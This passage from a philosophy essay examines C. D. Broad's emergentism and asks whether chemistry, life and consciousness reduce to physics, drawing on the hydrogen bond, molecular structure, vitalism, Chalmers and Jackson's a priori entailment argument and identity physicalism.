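By the 1960s, calculations were accurate enough to reveal errors in experiments. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule, the energy needed to separate its atoms. Their value differed by about one part in ten thousand from Gerhard Herzberg's measurement, the best available. Herzberg repeated the measurement with better equipment, and his new result agreed with their calculation.

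Measurements of the hydrogen molecule's dissociation energy have since become accurate to one part in a billion, according to work cited in *Precision measurement of the last bound states in H2* (2025). Physicists now use the molecule to test quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charge, to several parts per billion. *Integrals for relativistic nonadiabatic energies of H2 in exponential basis* (2024) reports small remaining discrepancies between theory and measurement, of one to three times the theoretical uncertainty, and attributes them most probably to an incomplete treatment of how the nuclei move. Any special chemical force in hydrogen would have to be small enough to fit within these discrepancies.

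The theory also explains which atoms combine. By Pauli's exclusion principle, two electrons can share the same spatial wave function only if their spins are opposite. Two hydrogen atoms can meet this condition, so they can form the bonding combination. Two helium atoms cannot, because each already has one electron of each spin. According to Esposito and Naddeo, the chemist Linus Pauling called the difference between hydrogen and helium "characteristically chemical" and thought that explaining it had founded a new science.

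London went on to count the bonds that other atoms could form. His method gives none for the inert gases, one for fluorine, none or two for oxygen, and one or three for nitrogen. So oxygen should be able to bond with two hydrogen atoms to form water, and nitrogen with three to form ammonia, the two compounds Broad used as examples.

By Broad's test, chemical bonding is mechanistic. Physicists had learnt the laws of quantum mechanics from the light that single atoms emit and absorb, and the same rule of combination applies to every collection of electrons and nuclei. The rule is far stranger than any Broad considered, since the state of a pair of electrons need not be fixed by the states of the two electrons separately. But an archangel who knew the laws and the rule could deduce that hydrogen atoms pair up without ever having seen hydrogen gas.

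### Why did emergentism lose its following?

Broad belonged to a group of mostly British writers, beginning with John Stuart Mill in 1843, whom philosophers now call the British Emergentists. By the middle of the twentieth century, few philosophers took their view seriously. In an influential 1992 essay, Brian McLaughlin argued that the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake and that quantum mechanics had discredited their view. On his reading, they believed that certain arrangements of particles exert forces beyond the basic forces of physics. The idea was coherent, but physicists found no such forces where the emergentists had most expected them.

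Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, reply that philosophers had been attacking the view from the start. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that if emergent properties really depend on the parts, emergentism is only materialism under another name, and if they are really independent, it is dualism. Other critics asked why Broad counted the motion of billiard balls as deducible, since we learn the laws of motion from experience just as we learn the laws of chemistry. Emergentists also told people to accept emergent qualities without explanation, with what Samuel Alexander called "natural piety". This drew contempt from the logical empiricists, who wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as science and expected the sciences to form a single system. Emergentism revived in the 1960s and 1970s, just as their influence was fading.

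Quantum theory did not look like a threat to emergentism at the time either. The entomologist William Wheeler listed it in 1926 as one of the signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence. In 1933 Niels Bohr, one of its founders, described the existence of life as "an elementary fact that cannot be explained". Hilbert and Sartenaer searched the literature and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious problem for the emergentists. McLaughlin had cited only two authors in support of his claim, and neither provided the evidence he needed.

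This is a good case against McLaughlin's history. But Wheeler spoke the year before Heitler and London published, and Bohr was writing about life, so neither remark shows that the emergentists were still right about chemical bonds. Hilbert and Sartenaer also set aside whether emergentism is false, and it may be wrong for reasons other than those that lost it its followers. The criticism about billiard balls, for example, leaves out what Broad had said about the taps. He accepted that we learn every rule of combination from experience, and asked only whether it carries over to new cases.

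Hilbert and Sartenaer conflate Broad's two claims. They use the smell of ammonia to illustrate his view that chemical laws are not deducible, although in that passage he assumes they are. In a later paper, *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism* (2026), they also question whether the standard modern version of emergentism is faithful to what the early emergentists meant.

### Does all of chemistry reduce to physics?

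The success with hydrogen does not settle the question for larger molecules. Broad mentioned acetone and propionaldehyde, two liquids that behave differently in chemical reactions. Each molecule of either liquid has three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and chemists attribute the differences to how the atoms are connected. Such compounds are called isomers.

To apply Schrödinger's equation, a physicist writes down the Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for the total energy of the particles that specifies their masses and charges and the forces between them. A molecule of either liquid has the same ten nuclei and 32 electrons, so the Hamiltonian is the same for both. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, concludes that nobody can strictly derive molecular structure from quantum mechanics.

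In practice, chemists avoid the problem with a method devised by Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer. Because even the lightest nucleus is over 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, they treat the nuclei as fixed, calculate the energy of the electrons around them, and repeat this for other positions of the nuclei. The results show an energy minimum for each stable arrangement, including one for acetone and one for propionaldehyde. Heitler and London had similarly calculated the energy for fixed distances between the nuclei. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, objects that chemists who do this assume the structure instead of deriving it, and concludes that they have not reduced structure to physics.

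One reply is that the Hamiltonian does not contain all the lower-level facts. We cannot work out where the planets are from Newton's law of gravity and the masses of the Sun and planets alone. We also need facts about their arrangement, but nobody thinks this makes the solar system something over and above its parts. Similarly, acetone and propionaldehyde differ in where their nuclei are, which is a fact about their parts.

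This answer is incomplete because nuclei also obey quantum mechanics, and the exact solutions of Schrödinger's equation for an isolated molecule do not generally give them a definite arrangement. The ammonia molecule, for example, is a low pyramid with nitrogen at the top, and the nitrogen can pass through the base to the other side. In the state of lowest energy it is on neither side, since the wave function combines both possibilities equally. Larger molecules, such as sugars, are nevertheless found in one definite form. According to Hendry, this is because a molecule's structure is strongly emergent and affects how its electrons and nuclei behave.

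*The strong emergence of molecular structure* points out a gap in Hendry's argument. Even if the quantum description of a molecule now is not enough to determine its quantum state later, it does not follow that the chemical structure determines it instead. Hendry would have to show this separately.

Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that the problem of molecular structure is an instance of the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. Schrödinger's equation often predicts that a measuring instrument will end up in a combination of two readings, but physicists only ever see one. Some physicists answer that wave functions collapse, others that particles always have definite positions, and others that both outcomes occur in separate branches of the universe. If any of these answers explains why a pointer has a definite position, it should also explain why a sugar molecule has a definite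 shape.

If they are right, molecular structure is no more an extra ingredient than the position of a pointer is. Even so, chemists cannot yet be said to have derived it, because physicists disagree about how to complete quantum mechanics. The derivation of the bond in a hydrogen molecule is more secure, because the only structural fact it needs is the distance between the two nuclei. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers care about the outcome partly because they think reduction would threaten the reality of chemical things and emergence would support it.

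### Language, life and light

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out if someone touched it in a certain place. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He reasoned that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, and that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to have enough parts to act in all the situations in which reason guides us.

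Descartes was wrong to assume that a machine needs a separate part for each thing it does. A pocket calculator can do many different sums by applying the same few rules repeatedly. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine with a finite set of rules that could carry out any procedure a person could write down as exact instructions. Computer programs now converse fluently on almost any subject. Descartes was reasoning about machines such as clocks and fountains, and he could not have known what other mechanisms could do.

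The vitalists, who believed that living things depend on something beyond physics and chemistry, made a similar mistake about embryos. Around 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg and found that each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He reasoned that cutting a machine in half cannot produce two whole machines, so he proposed that a non-material agent, which he called an entelechy, directs development.

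Broad gave two good replies. The first was that nobody had ever isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see what would happen. The second was that the smallest fragment a biologist can cut from an embryo may still contain a huge number of similar microscopic structures, each very complex. He turned out to be right about the second point, because each of Driesch's two cells contained a full copy of the animal's DNA.

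Broad himself leaned towards a milder view that he called emergent vitalism. It has no entelechies, but it allows that the laws of living things might not follow from the chemistry of lifeless ones. Sartenaer (2018), in *Disentangling the Vitalism–Emergentism Knot*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether emergentism was a kind of vitalism. Broad suggested the power of reproduction as a possible example of an irreducible property of life. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick found that DNA consists of two matching strands, each of which can serve as a template for a new partner, and the molecular basis of heredity is now understood as ordinary chemistry.

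Broad also argued that anyone who thinks organisms are machines ought to believe in a designer. If matter has only the properties that physicists and chemists ascribe to it, he saw no reason to expect it to form such special arrangements by itself. Natural selection explains much of how such arrangements could arise, since small useful changes accumulate in things that already reproduce. But it does not explain how the first reproducing things arose, and biologists have yet to agree on an explanation.

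In a 1990 article, Patricia and Paul Churchland imagined a sceptic who rejects James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The sceptic argues that if the theory were true, a man waving a magnet about in a dark room would light it up. The room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that electric and magnetic forces could never constitute light. The Churchlands were replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a computer program could never be enough for understanding.

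The sceptic is mistaken about quantities. A magnet that moves up and down three times a second does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are about 100,000 kilometres long. Visible light waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long and oscillate hundreds of trillions of times a second. Someone who knew this would not expect the room to light up. The Churchlands suggest that we may be in the sceptic's position about the mind.

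### Was anything left over?

Chalmers thinks these cases differ from consciousness because they involved explaining functions, the things a system does. To explain a function, we only have to find a mechanism that performs it. The vitalists wanted to know how living things grow, reproduce and repair themselves, and they doubted that any physical mechanism could do these things. The doubt went away when biologists found the mechanisms, because nobody thought that a further thing called life still needed explaining. But Chalmers says we could explain everything a brain does and still ask why any of it feels like something.

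This fits Descartes and Driesch well. Descartes doubted that a machine could hold a conversation, and Driesch doubted that a machine could develop as an embryo does. Some people now deny that a fluent program understands what it is discussing. If they mean that it cannot do everything a person can do with words, better programs may prove them wrong. But they may mean that it has no conscious experience, which returns us to the question of consciousness.

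Broad accepted that silver and chlorine, correctly arranged, suffice for the properties of silver chloride, but he doubted that anyone could deduce those properties. His view is closer to the modern dispute about consciousness than Chalmers's description of the vitalists suggests, since many people who think consciousness is irreducible accept that the right brain activity always brings it about. But Broad defined chemical behaviour by what substances do to one another, so once physicists could derive how atoms attract, repel and combine, nobody was left asking for a separate explanation of why they are bonded.

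Not every vitalist thought in terms of functions. The botanist Nehemiah Grew wrote in 1701 that the parts of a watch are no more alive when properly put together than when they lie in a heap. He seems to have thought that no kind of organisation, however well it worked, would amount to life. Brian Garrett argued in 2006 that the comparison with vitalism therefore has more force than Chalmers allows. Chalmers could reply that Grew's idea of life may have included feeling, in which case Grew's intuition survives as the one about consciousness. Either way, at least one vitalist seems to have thought that something would be left over.

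Whether light is an independent precedent depends on what the sceptic thinks is missing from the dark room. If it is something that lights up objects and affects people's eyes, Maxwell's theory explains it. If it is brightness as we experience it, the sceptic is already talking about consciousness, so the example is not independent.

People found it easier to distinguish temperature from the feeling of heat after they had accepted the physics. Broad wrote that the laws connecting the motion of particles with a temperature of 57°C "cannot possibly be reduced" to laws about motion alone. He grouped temperature with colour as a quality that we perceive. Yet physicists can explain why a thermometer in a gas reads 57°C by how fast the molecules move. A defender of Broad will say that he meant the hotness we feel, but a figure in degrees is an odd way to describe a feeling. He appears to have been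 certain that both the temperature and the feeling were irreducible, and he was wrong about the temperature.

This counts somewhat against his certainty about smell, and it also suggests why the precedents are weaker than they look. Scientists explained heat and light partly by separating what happens in the object from how it feels or looks to an observer. They could then explain the object without explaining the observer's experience. Nobody can explain experience itself this way, because there is no further observer whose experience could be set aside.

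### The smell of ammonia

Broad's mistake was to judge chemistry the most promising example of emergence. The bonds he thought nobody could predict turned out to follow from the physics of electrons and nuclei. He had qualified his view enough that he could have given it up without embarrassment.

None of this affects what Broad said about smell, because his ammonia example already grants the archangel a complete mechanistic chemistry. Later findings about the nose don't affect it either, since he expected the archangel to predict such things. In 1991 Linda Buck and Richard Axel identified a large family of genes for the receptors to which odour molecules bind, and physiologists have since traced many of the signals that travel from these receptors to the brain.

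Scientists can now predict some smells, but they do it in a way that Broad's argument allows for. In 2023 Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues trained a computer model on descriptions of how about 5,000 molecules smell and tested it on 400 others. For most of these, the model's predictions were closer to the average judgement of a trained panel than a typical panel member's were. The model relied on people's reports of how similar molecules smell, and Broad had said that the archangel would need someone to tell him how a substance smells.

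The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the passage as an early version of what is now known as the knowledge argument. The argument is that the archangel knows every physical truth but not how ammonia smells, so some truths are not physical. The Encyclopedia notes that this would not by itself prove emergentism, since a dualist who thinks minds are separate substances could accept it too. Identity physicalists answer that the archangel already knows this fact and lacks only the way of thinking about it that comes from having smelled ammonia.

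Those who hold the ignorance view can argue instead that the archangel may not know enough. Suppose that in 1925 he had known the charge and position of every particle in two hydrogen atoms, but only classical laws of force. He would have concluded, correctly, that a strong bond does not follow from those laws. Daniel Stoljar, who defends the ignorance view, cites Broad and Descartes as people misled by missing knowledge in this way. A defender of the smell intuition will reply that quantum mechanics only gave the archangel better laws about how things are arranged and how they change, and that he already knew enough about arrangement and change to see that no smell would follow.

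## Must a successful reduction let us deduce the higher-level facts?

Broad's archangel could deduce everything about ammonia except its smell. This contrast between the smell and the rest counts against physicalism only if he really could deduce the rest. Heitler and London derived the bond between two hydrogen atoms, but nobody has deduced from the laws of electrons and nuclei that a certain bottle contains ammonia, or that water covers much of the Earth. Perhaps nobody could, even with unlimited time. In that case chemists and biologists make successful reductions without a priori entailment, and our inability to deduce pain from facts about the brain would not be evidence that pain is special.

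Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker held in 1999 that a reduction can succeed without letting us deduce the higher-level facts. They assumed that water is entirely physical, but argued that nobody could derive the facts about it from physics by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that an ideal reasoner could. Chalmers and Jackson both think that a physicalist must hold that such a deduction is possible, but they disagree about consciousness. Chalmers thinks that nobody could deduce it from physics and rejects physicalism, whereas Jackson, who once agreed with him, now thinks that an ideal reasoner could and accepts physicalism.

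### The starting point

Chalmers and Jackson start with the same P as the zombie argument and add three things to it, because P alone leaves open many facts that have little to do with the mind.

One is T, a "that's all" clause like the one defenders of the zombie argument use to exclude ghosts. Without it, we couldn't deduce that there are no angels, or that every living thing contains DNA.

P does not specify where the reasoner is. Suppose the universe contains another inhabited planet, whose seas consist of XYZ. P would describe both planets in full, but a person who knew P could not tell which of them she lived on, or whether the liquid in her taps was H2O. So they add I, which identifies the reasoner and the present moment.

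The remaining addition is Q, which stands for the complete truth about everyone's experiences. Whether something is red or hot seems to depend partly on how it looks or feels to people, and we recognise water partly by its look and taste. If nobody can deduce from physics how things look, nobody can deduce from physics which things are red either.

The result is PQTI. Chalmers and Jackson claim that for any ordinary truth M about natural things such as water, gold or living creatures, a person could know a priori that if PQTI is true, so is M. They are inclined to think that the same holds for every truth, but they do not argue for this, and they leave open whether morality and mathematics are exceptions.

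The question was whether physics is enough, but adding Q lets us compare water with consciousness. If a reasoner can deduce everything about water from physics and Q together, then any failure to deduce it from physics alone is a failure to deduce experience, and there is only one gap to explain.

This defence creates a problem, which Elpidorou, in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, credits Joseph Levine with noticing. If the facts about water depend on Q, and nobody can deduce Q from physics, then nobody can deduce the facts about water from physics either. A physicalist could then say that water is physical although its presence does not follow a priori from physics, and ask why pain should be any different. Chalmers and Jackson would answer that the facts about water cannot be deduced from physics only because they depend on experience. Even so, the example of water no longer shows that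 a complete deduction from physics alone is ever possible.

### From particles to seas

The deduction has two steps. The reasoner first works out, still in the language of physics, the shapes, masses, movements and composition of large objects. With the help of Q, she also works out how they look and feel to people nearby. She then applies her ordinary concepts to this description. If a clear liquid made of H2O fills the large basins of her planet, runs in its rivers and keeps its animals alive, she concludes that water covers much of the planet.

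Chalmers and Jackson imagine a machine that would let a human do this. A supercomputer stores P and does the calculations, and a virtual-reality device gives the user any experience described in Q. A woman who had put aside all her beliefs about the world could use the machine to look at any place and time, find out what was there, and decide whether it was water. The machine would give her only the information in PQTI and some arithmetic, so they conclude that if she could reach the answer, it follows a priori from PQTI.

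There is no definition of "water" in the language of physics, and one might expect her to need one. They reply with an example that the philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most readers judge that it isn't knowledge.

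Readers make this judgement without a definition of knowledge. After decades of trying, philosophers still have no definition that most of them accept, and they reject proposed definitions because of examples like Smith's. Readers reach a conclusion about what Smith knows from a story that does not use the word "know". They also don't need evidence that Smith exists, since they are judging only what would be true if the story were true. Chalmers and Jackson think we apply "water" to a full description of the world in the same way.

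### Water, line by line

Elpidorou sets out the second step of the deduction as a short argument. With a small change to the wording, it runs:

1. H2O covers much of this planet.
2. H2O is the watery stuff around here.
3. Water is the watery stuff around here.
4. So water covers much of this planet.

"Watery" is shorthand for a long description of a clear liquid that people drink, that falls as rain, and so on.

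Everyone agrees that people had to learn from experience that H2O covers much of this planet. Chalmers and Jackson hold that experience is needed only to discover PQTI. Someone who already had PQTI could find the clusters of two hydrogen nuclei and one oxygen nucleus, and see how many of them lie on the surface of her planet. Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who has never heard that water consists of molecules. They give her a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of some boiling water, and point out that she could not conclude that water was boiling. For all she knows, the description fits a planet where the watery stuff is XYZ, and she would have to learn from experience that it applies to her own surroundings. But I, the indexical part of PQTI, already includes that information, so the example counts against deducing the conclusion from P alone, but not from PQTI.

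The next line, that H2O is the watery stuff around here, depends partly on simplicity. P implies that H2O flows and falls as rain, and Q covers its look and taste, but the line also implies that nothing else plays the same part. Block and Stalnaker illustrate the difficulty by imagining a non-physical substance, ghost heat, that does everything the motion of molecules does, alongside it. There would then be two kinds of heat, and it would be false that heat is the motion of molecules. No experiment could exclude ghost heat, and physics textbooks don't include the claim that it doesn't exist. We reject it because a theory without it is simpler. Block and Stalnaker conclude that the identity of heat with molecular motion rests partly on such considerations and does not follow from the physics.

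Chalmers and Jackson accept most of this. Simplicity is one of our reasons for believing T, the clause that excludes ghost heat, but a reasoner who already has T does not need to appeal to simplicity. Block and Stalnaker correctly object that T is not part of microphysics, but this does not matter here, because defenders of the zombie argument add T to P and still find that they can conceive of P without pain.

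Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Bridge Laws versus Descriptivism*, doubts that a rival to H2O is coherent. If the morning star and the evening star are both planets and are always in the same place, they must be one planet, because two planets cannot share a place. Similarly, a glass could not be full of water and also full of H2O if these were two different liquids. The argument is convincing for liquids but less so for heat, since it isn't obvious that a warm body has room for only one kind of warmth.

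The remaining line is "water is the watery stuff around here". Chalmers and Jackson hold that anyone who has the concept of water can know this a priori, or at least know how the concept would apply to any sufficiently detailed description. Block and Stalnaker think that this knowledge also depends on experience, because when we decide what we would call water in some strange situation, we draw on theories and rules of method absorbed from our scientific culture. People with a different scientific education might reasonably answer differently, even though we feel that we are only analyzing a concept.

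Chalmers and Jackson reply that a belief that the world is simple doesn't help to justify what we say about water. Given a full description of a very untidy world, with many kinds of watery stuff and no simple laws, we can often still say what would count as water if that description were true of our own world. The belief that the world is simple can't justify our answer, because the description contradicts it. In a tidy world we don't need the belief as separate evidence either, because we can tell from the description that the world is tidy.

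The reply works against background beliefs about what the world is like, but less well against a rule of method, such as not supposing there are two things where one will do, because no description could contradict a rule. If people trust the rule because it has served scientists well, their judgements about water may still depend on experience. But we usually rely on simplicity to guess at facts we don't have, and a reasoner with PQTI has no such facts left to guess, only a question about how to use a word.

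Sometimes even a full lower-level description leaves open whether a higher-level term applies. When chemists found that jade was two different minerals, people went on calling both of them jade, but they could perhaps have kept the name for only one. That choice did not depend on any unknown fact about the stones. Chalmers and Jackson say that in such cases the old concept may not have settled the matter, and speakers refined it. Few people would say this about pain, because whether a patient is in pain does not seem to be a question about how to use the word.

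The conclusion that water covers much of this planet follows from the other lines by logic alone, so neither side thinks this step depends on experience.

### Is the concept enough?

Thomas Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, accepts for the sake of argument that we can make these judgements from an armchair, but asks why anyone should think they come from our concepts alone. He borrows an example from Terry Horgan and David Henderson, in which a customer asks why one computer monitor is better than another and has to learn what a pixel is. In the same conversation she learns many other facts about monitors, perhaps including that Samsung makes them. She can later judge from a description that a monitor is good, without any new evidence, but her judgement does not follow from the concept of a pixel. We may have learned the word "water" in the same way, along with many facts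 about water.

The Gettier example may not help either. As Timothy Williamson points out, a few philosophers insist that Smith does know that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. They may be bad judges of knowledge, but they speak English and understand the word "know". So the usual verdict, that Smith doesn't know, seems to require more than understanding the word.

Chalmers and Jackson could answer that the judgements need only be a priori, whether or not they come from concepts. Polger objects that this would commit them to substantial knowledge of the world that comes neither from experience nor from the meanings of words. Physicalists have no obvious obligation to believe in such knowledge.

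Polger concedes that he has only shown that other explanations of our judgements are available. He also holds that all the replies to Block and Stalnaker depend on the comparison with Gettier. The argument about the untidy world does not depend on it, because it starts only from the armchair judgements that he accepts. The argument gives some reason to doubt his suggestion that tacit beliefs about the world justify what we say about water. But it does not affect another possibility he takes from Williamson, that we rely on a general skill at working out what would be true if things were different. We acquire this skill through long experience, and it need not consist of beliefs that a description could contradict.

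### Finding the objects

The Gettier example about Smith is described in terms of beliefs, cars and cities. A reader given only the positions of all the particles in Smith, Jones and Barcelona would have no idea whether Smith knew anything. Elpidorou concludes that the example cannot support a deduction that begins with particles. Similarly, a competent speaker can recognise water from a description of a clear, drinkable liquid but may fail to recognise it from a description of molecules, and we don't say that such a speaker lacks the concept of water.

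The reasoner is supposed to avoid this problem by first working out what the large things are like, but Elpidorou objects to this step too. The reasoner has a list of particles with their positions and movements. To find a lake in it, she must already know that large things consist of particles and which collections of particles count as things, including how close together the particles must be and how long they must move together. He compares her to someone who must work out what a picture shows from an array of pixels. If we put the rules for grouping particles into P, or into the concept of a lake, she can find the lake, but the claim that she can becomes trivial.

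Some of this is too demanding. Nobody has an exact rule for when a drying puddle stops being a puddle, and the reasoner does not need a sharper concept than ours. She also has Q, which plays almost no part in his objection. A person with only a grid of coloured dots might not realise that it was a picture of a dog, but she could find out if she also knew what people see when they look at it. PQTI includes this kind of information, and any laws that connect physical states with experiences. But if the reasoner needs Q even to find the lake, then the deduction depends on experience from the start, and Levine's point applies with more force.

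Mass is a good test of whether the step from small to large is a priori. Suppose someone glues a 2 kg block to a 3 kg block and pushes the lighter one with a force of 10 newtons. The lighter block pushes the heavier one with some force c, and by Newton's third law the heavier one pushes back equally hard. If both accelerate at a rate a, Newton's second law gives:

lighter block: 10 − c = 2a

heavier block: c = 3a

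Adding the equations removes c and gives 10 = 5a, so the blocks accelerate at 2 metres per second per second, as a single 5 kg block would. Newton's laws for the parts therefore determine how the pair will move. To conclude that the pair has a mass of 5 kg, we also have to treat it as one body and take a body's mass to be whatever relates the force on it to its acceleration. *Mass additivity and a priori entailment*, a 2015 article in *Synthese*, concludes that physicists' explanation of why masses add up does not fit the deductive model well as it stands, but does fit once we reconstruct it using some distinctively philosophical concepts.

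A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately, because binding releases energy, and therefore mass. So nobody could know a priori that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Chalmers and Jackson foresaw this kind of worry and let P include principles about how masses combine. This is reasonable, since those principles belong to physics. It would not be reasonable to include a principle such as "particles arranged like this are a lake", which is the sort of thing the deduction is meant to establish.

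Esa Diaz-Leon (2011), in *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment*, makes the same point by considering what it takes to have a concept. To have the concept of water, someone may need to be able to infer truths about water from other truths. Requiring her to infer them from lower-level truths, such as truths about particles, is much more demanding. Diaz-Leon argues that the deduction needs this stronger requirement, which makes the idea of a priori knowledge trivial. If having a concept includes knowing what its object consists of, a great deal of chemistry becomes a priori. According to Elpidorou, she adds that we would then have no grounds for denying that truths about experience follow a priori from physics, since we could build facts about the brain into the concept of pain. Elpidorou doubts this last step because concepts of experience may work differently from concepts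 of substances such as water.

Chalmers has replied to the charge of triviality by saying that such knowledge may only help a person entertain a hypothesis, much as someone may need experience to acquire the concept of pain. Elpidorou answers that knowing what water is made of would give a person the conclusion that H2O is water, not just help her entertain it.

A better reply is that Chalmers and Jackson credit someone who has the concept of water with a general ability to work out what water is from a description of the world, not with knowing that water is H2O. Given a description in which XYZ filled the seas, she would conclude that water is XYZ. A concept with the chemistry of H2O built into it would give the wrong answer in that case, so it is not trivial to claim that people have this ability. Whether they could exercise it on a bare list of particles is still uncertain, and the Gettier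 example does not help decide this.

### Hands and fingers

Some people who know that water is H2O understand the reduction better than others. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hand vs. Fingers*, asks whether your hand picks up a cup, or your fingers, thumb and palm do. If you measure the force that the fingers, thumb and palm exert on the cup, there is none left over for the hand. Nobody concludes that hands do nothing, because anyone who pictures the fingers, thumb and palm in place is already picturing a hand, and sees how the hand reduces to its parts.

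He contrasts her with someone who has only scanners, one that shows a hand as a dot on a screen and others that show fingers, thumbs and palms in the same way. The dots always appear close together, so this second person might guess that a hand consists of fingers, a thumb and a palm, or somebody might tell her. She would then know that the reduction holds, but she could still imagine the hand's dot drifting away from the others.

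Most of us are in her position with water. We learned at school that it is H2O, and we can imagine that our teachers were wrong. A chemist also knows that the molecules are bent and carry slight electric charges at their ends, so they cling together, and that this is why water is liquid at temperatures where methane, whose molecules weigh almost the same, is a gas. Chalmers and Jackson's ideal reasoner would see everything, and would find the idea of H2O in all the rivers and taps but no water as silly as the idea of fingers, thumb and palm in place but no hand.

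A student can check every line of Heitler and London's calculation and still have little idea why the atoms attract each other, so deducing a higher-level fact is not quite the same as seeing how the reduction works. But after following the calculation, the student can no longer suppose that the laws hold and the atoms don't bind, whereas the woman with the scanners can still suppose that the hand might wander off.

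The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that consciousness is not like a hand, because "hand" means fingers, thumb and palm joined in the usual way, but "consciousness" doesn't mean anything that neurons do. Yudkowsky agreed that merely saying that the mind is the brain is unsatisfying, but he thought this was because nobody had yet found the reduction. He also thought that a person's inability to imagine something is only a fact about her brain. He expects a successful reduction to remove the mystery, so he demands as much from one as Chalmers does.

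Chappell's point about meaning is weaker than it looks. Nobody in 1700 meant H2O by "water", and Chalmers and Jackson have argued that we can deduce higher-level facts without defining the higher-level terms. But Yudkowsky does not say what the missing reduction would be like. Chappell can still say that we have some idea of what would count as finding water in a description of molecules, but none of what would count as finding pain in a description of neurons.

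### What "in principle" hides

No human being could grasp all of PQTI, so Chalmers and Jackson, like others in this debate, appeal to a reasoner without human limits. A theorem about materials shows that this reasoner might need to be more capable than a mathematician who never tires, never makes mistakes and has unlimited paper.

According to quantum mechanics, a material has a state of lowest energy and other states above it. If there is a definite jump from the lowest energy to the next, physicists say the material has a spectral gap, and disturbing the material takes at least that much energy. In a material without a gap, an arbitrarily small amount of energy is enough. The difference strongly affects how materials behave near absolute zero.

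In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material, whether it has a spectral gap, even given a complete microscopic description of the material. Their proof uses an infinite flat grid of identical particles, each of which interacts only with its nearest neighbours by the same rule. A finite list of numbers specifies the rule, and the rule fixes everything about the grid. They showed how to choose the rule so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer program running, and whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. An algorithm that could always decide whether a material has a gap could be used to tell this, so no such algorithm exists.

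They also proved that for any consistent set of mathematical axioms that a computer could list, there is a grid for which nobody could prove from those axioms whether it has a gap.

Yet no one would think that a spectral gap is something over and above the particles and their interactions. It is a higher-level property that the lower-level facts guarantee, although a tireless mathematician might never be able to deduce it. Someone who holds that every reducible property is deducible in principle has to imagine a more powerful reasoner, perhaps one who can complete infinitely many steps and so see that a program runs for ever. That idea is coherent, but it should make us less confident about what such a reasoner could not deduce. The claim that she could never deduce pain from P covers all reasoning with infinitely many steps, and we have little experience of such reasoning.

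The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary materials, and it does not show that anything about real water is undecidable. It concerns an infinite grid, and a computer could in principle calculate the energies of any finite sample. It also requires particles with an enormous number of internal states, far more than atoms have in any material that physicists usually study.

The result isn't a ready comparison for pain either. Physicists who read the proof can see why the rule for neighbouring particles settles whether there is a gap, and they know that the answer depends on whether a certain program stops. They lack only a method that always gives the answer, whereas people puzzled by the burned hand are not asking for a better method of calculation.

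## Can a discovered identity stand when nobody can see why it holds?

Suppose neuroscientists found a kind of brain activity, B, that occurred whenever someone was in pain and at no other time. They might still be unable to deduce from a complete description of B that it hurts. Identity physicalists accept this, and most of them accept that zombies are conceivable. But they hold that pain and B could still be the same thing, and that we would learn this by weighing evidence, as chemists learned that water is H2O.

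### The case for identity

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, points out that the evidence that pain is B would include more than their occurring together. Injury causes both, and both seem to make people pull their hands away from hot stoves. As far as physiologists can tell, the hand's movement has a sufficient physical cause in the nerves and muscles. It is hard to see what pain could add to that cause unless pain is B, in which case pain moves the hand because B does.

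The causal closure of the physical is the assumption that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Scientists did not always believe this and, according to Papineau in *The Problem of Consciousness*, long allowed for special chemical, vital and mental forces. Most gave up mental forces only in the middle of the twentieth century, when physiologists worked out in detail how neurons use electricity and chemistry. So the lower-level findings that favour identity are as much about how neurons work as about what accompanies pain.

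We reject ghost heat on grounds of simplicity, and Block and Stalnaker think the same grounds could lead us to identify pain with a brain state, B. If pain merely accompanied B, we would need a law to connect the two and could ask why that law holds. An identity needs no such law, so the question doesn't arise.

Papineau agrees that identities need no explanation. We can ask why Samuel Clemens wrote under another name, but not why he was Mark Twain, because he could not have failed to be himself. Similarly, Papineau thinks it makes sense to ask why B comes with pain only if pain is something other than B.

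Many physicalists still feel the force of the question. Papineau thinks this is because they don't fully believe their own theory. They often describe the brain as "giving rise to" consciousness, as fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. They also find zombies possible at first sight, although anyone who knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman finds it absurd that Cicero might have existed without Tully. Papineau thinks science has overridden the intuition that pain is something extra without removing it, just as people who know that the Earth moves still feel that the ground beneath them is motionless.

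He also predicts that someone who fully accepted the identity would find nothing left to explain. The prediction is hard to test because he thinks hardly anyone fully accepts it.

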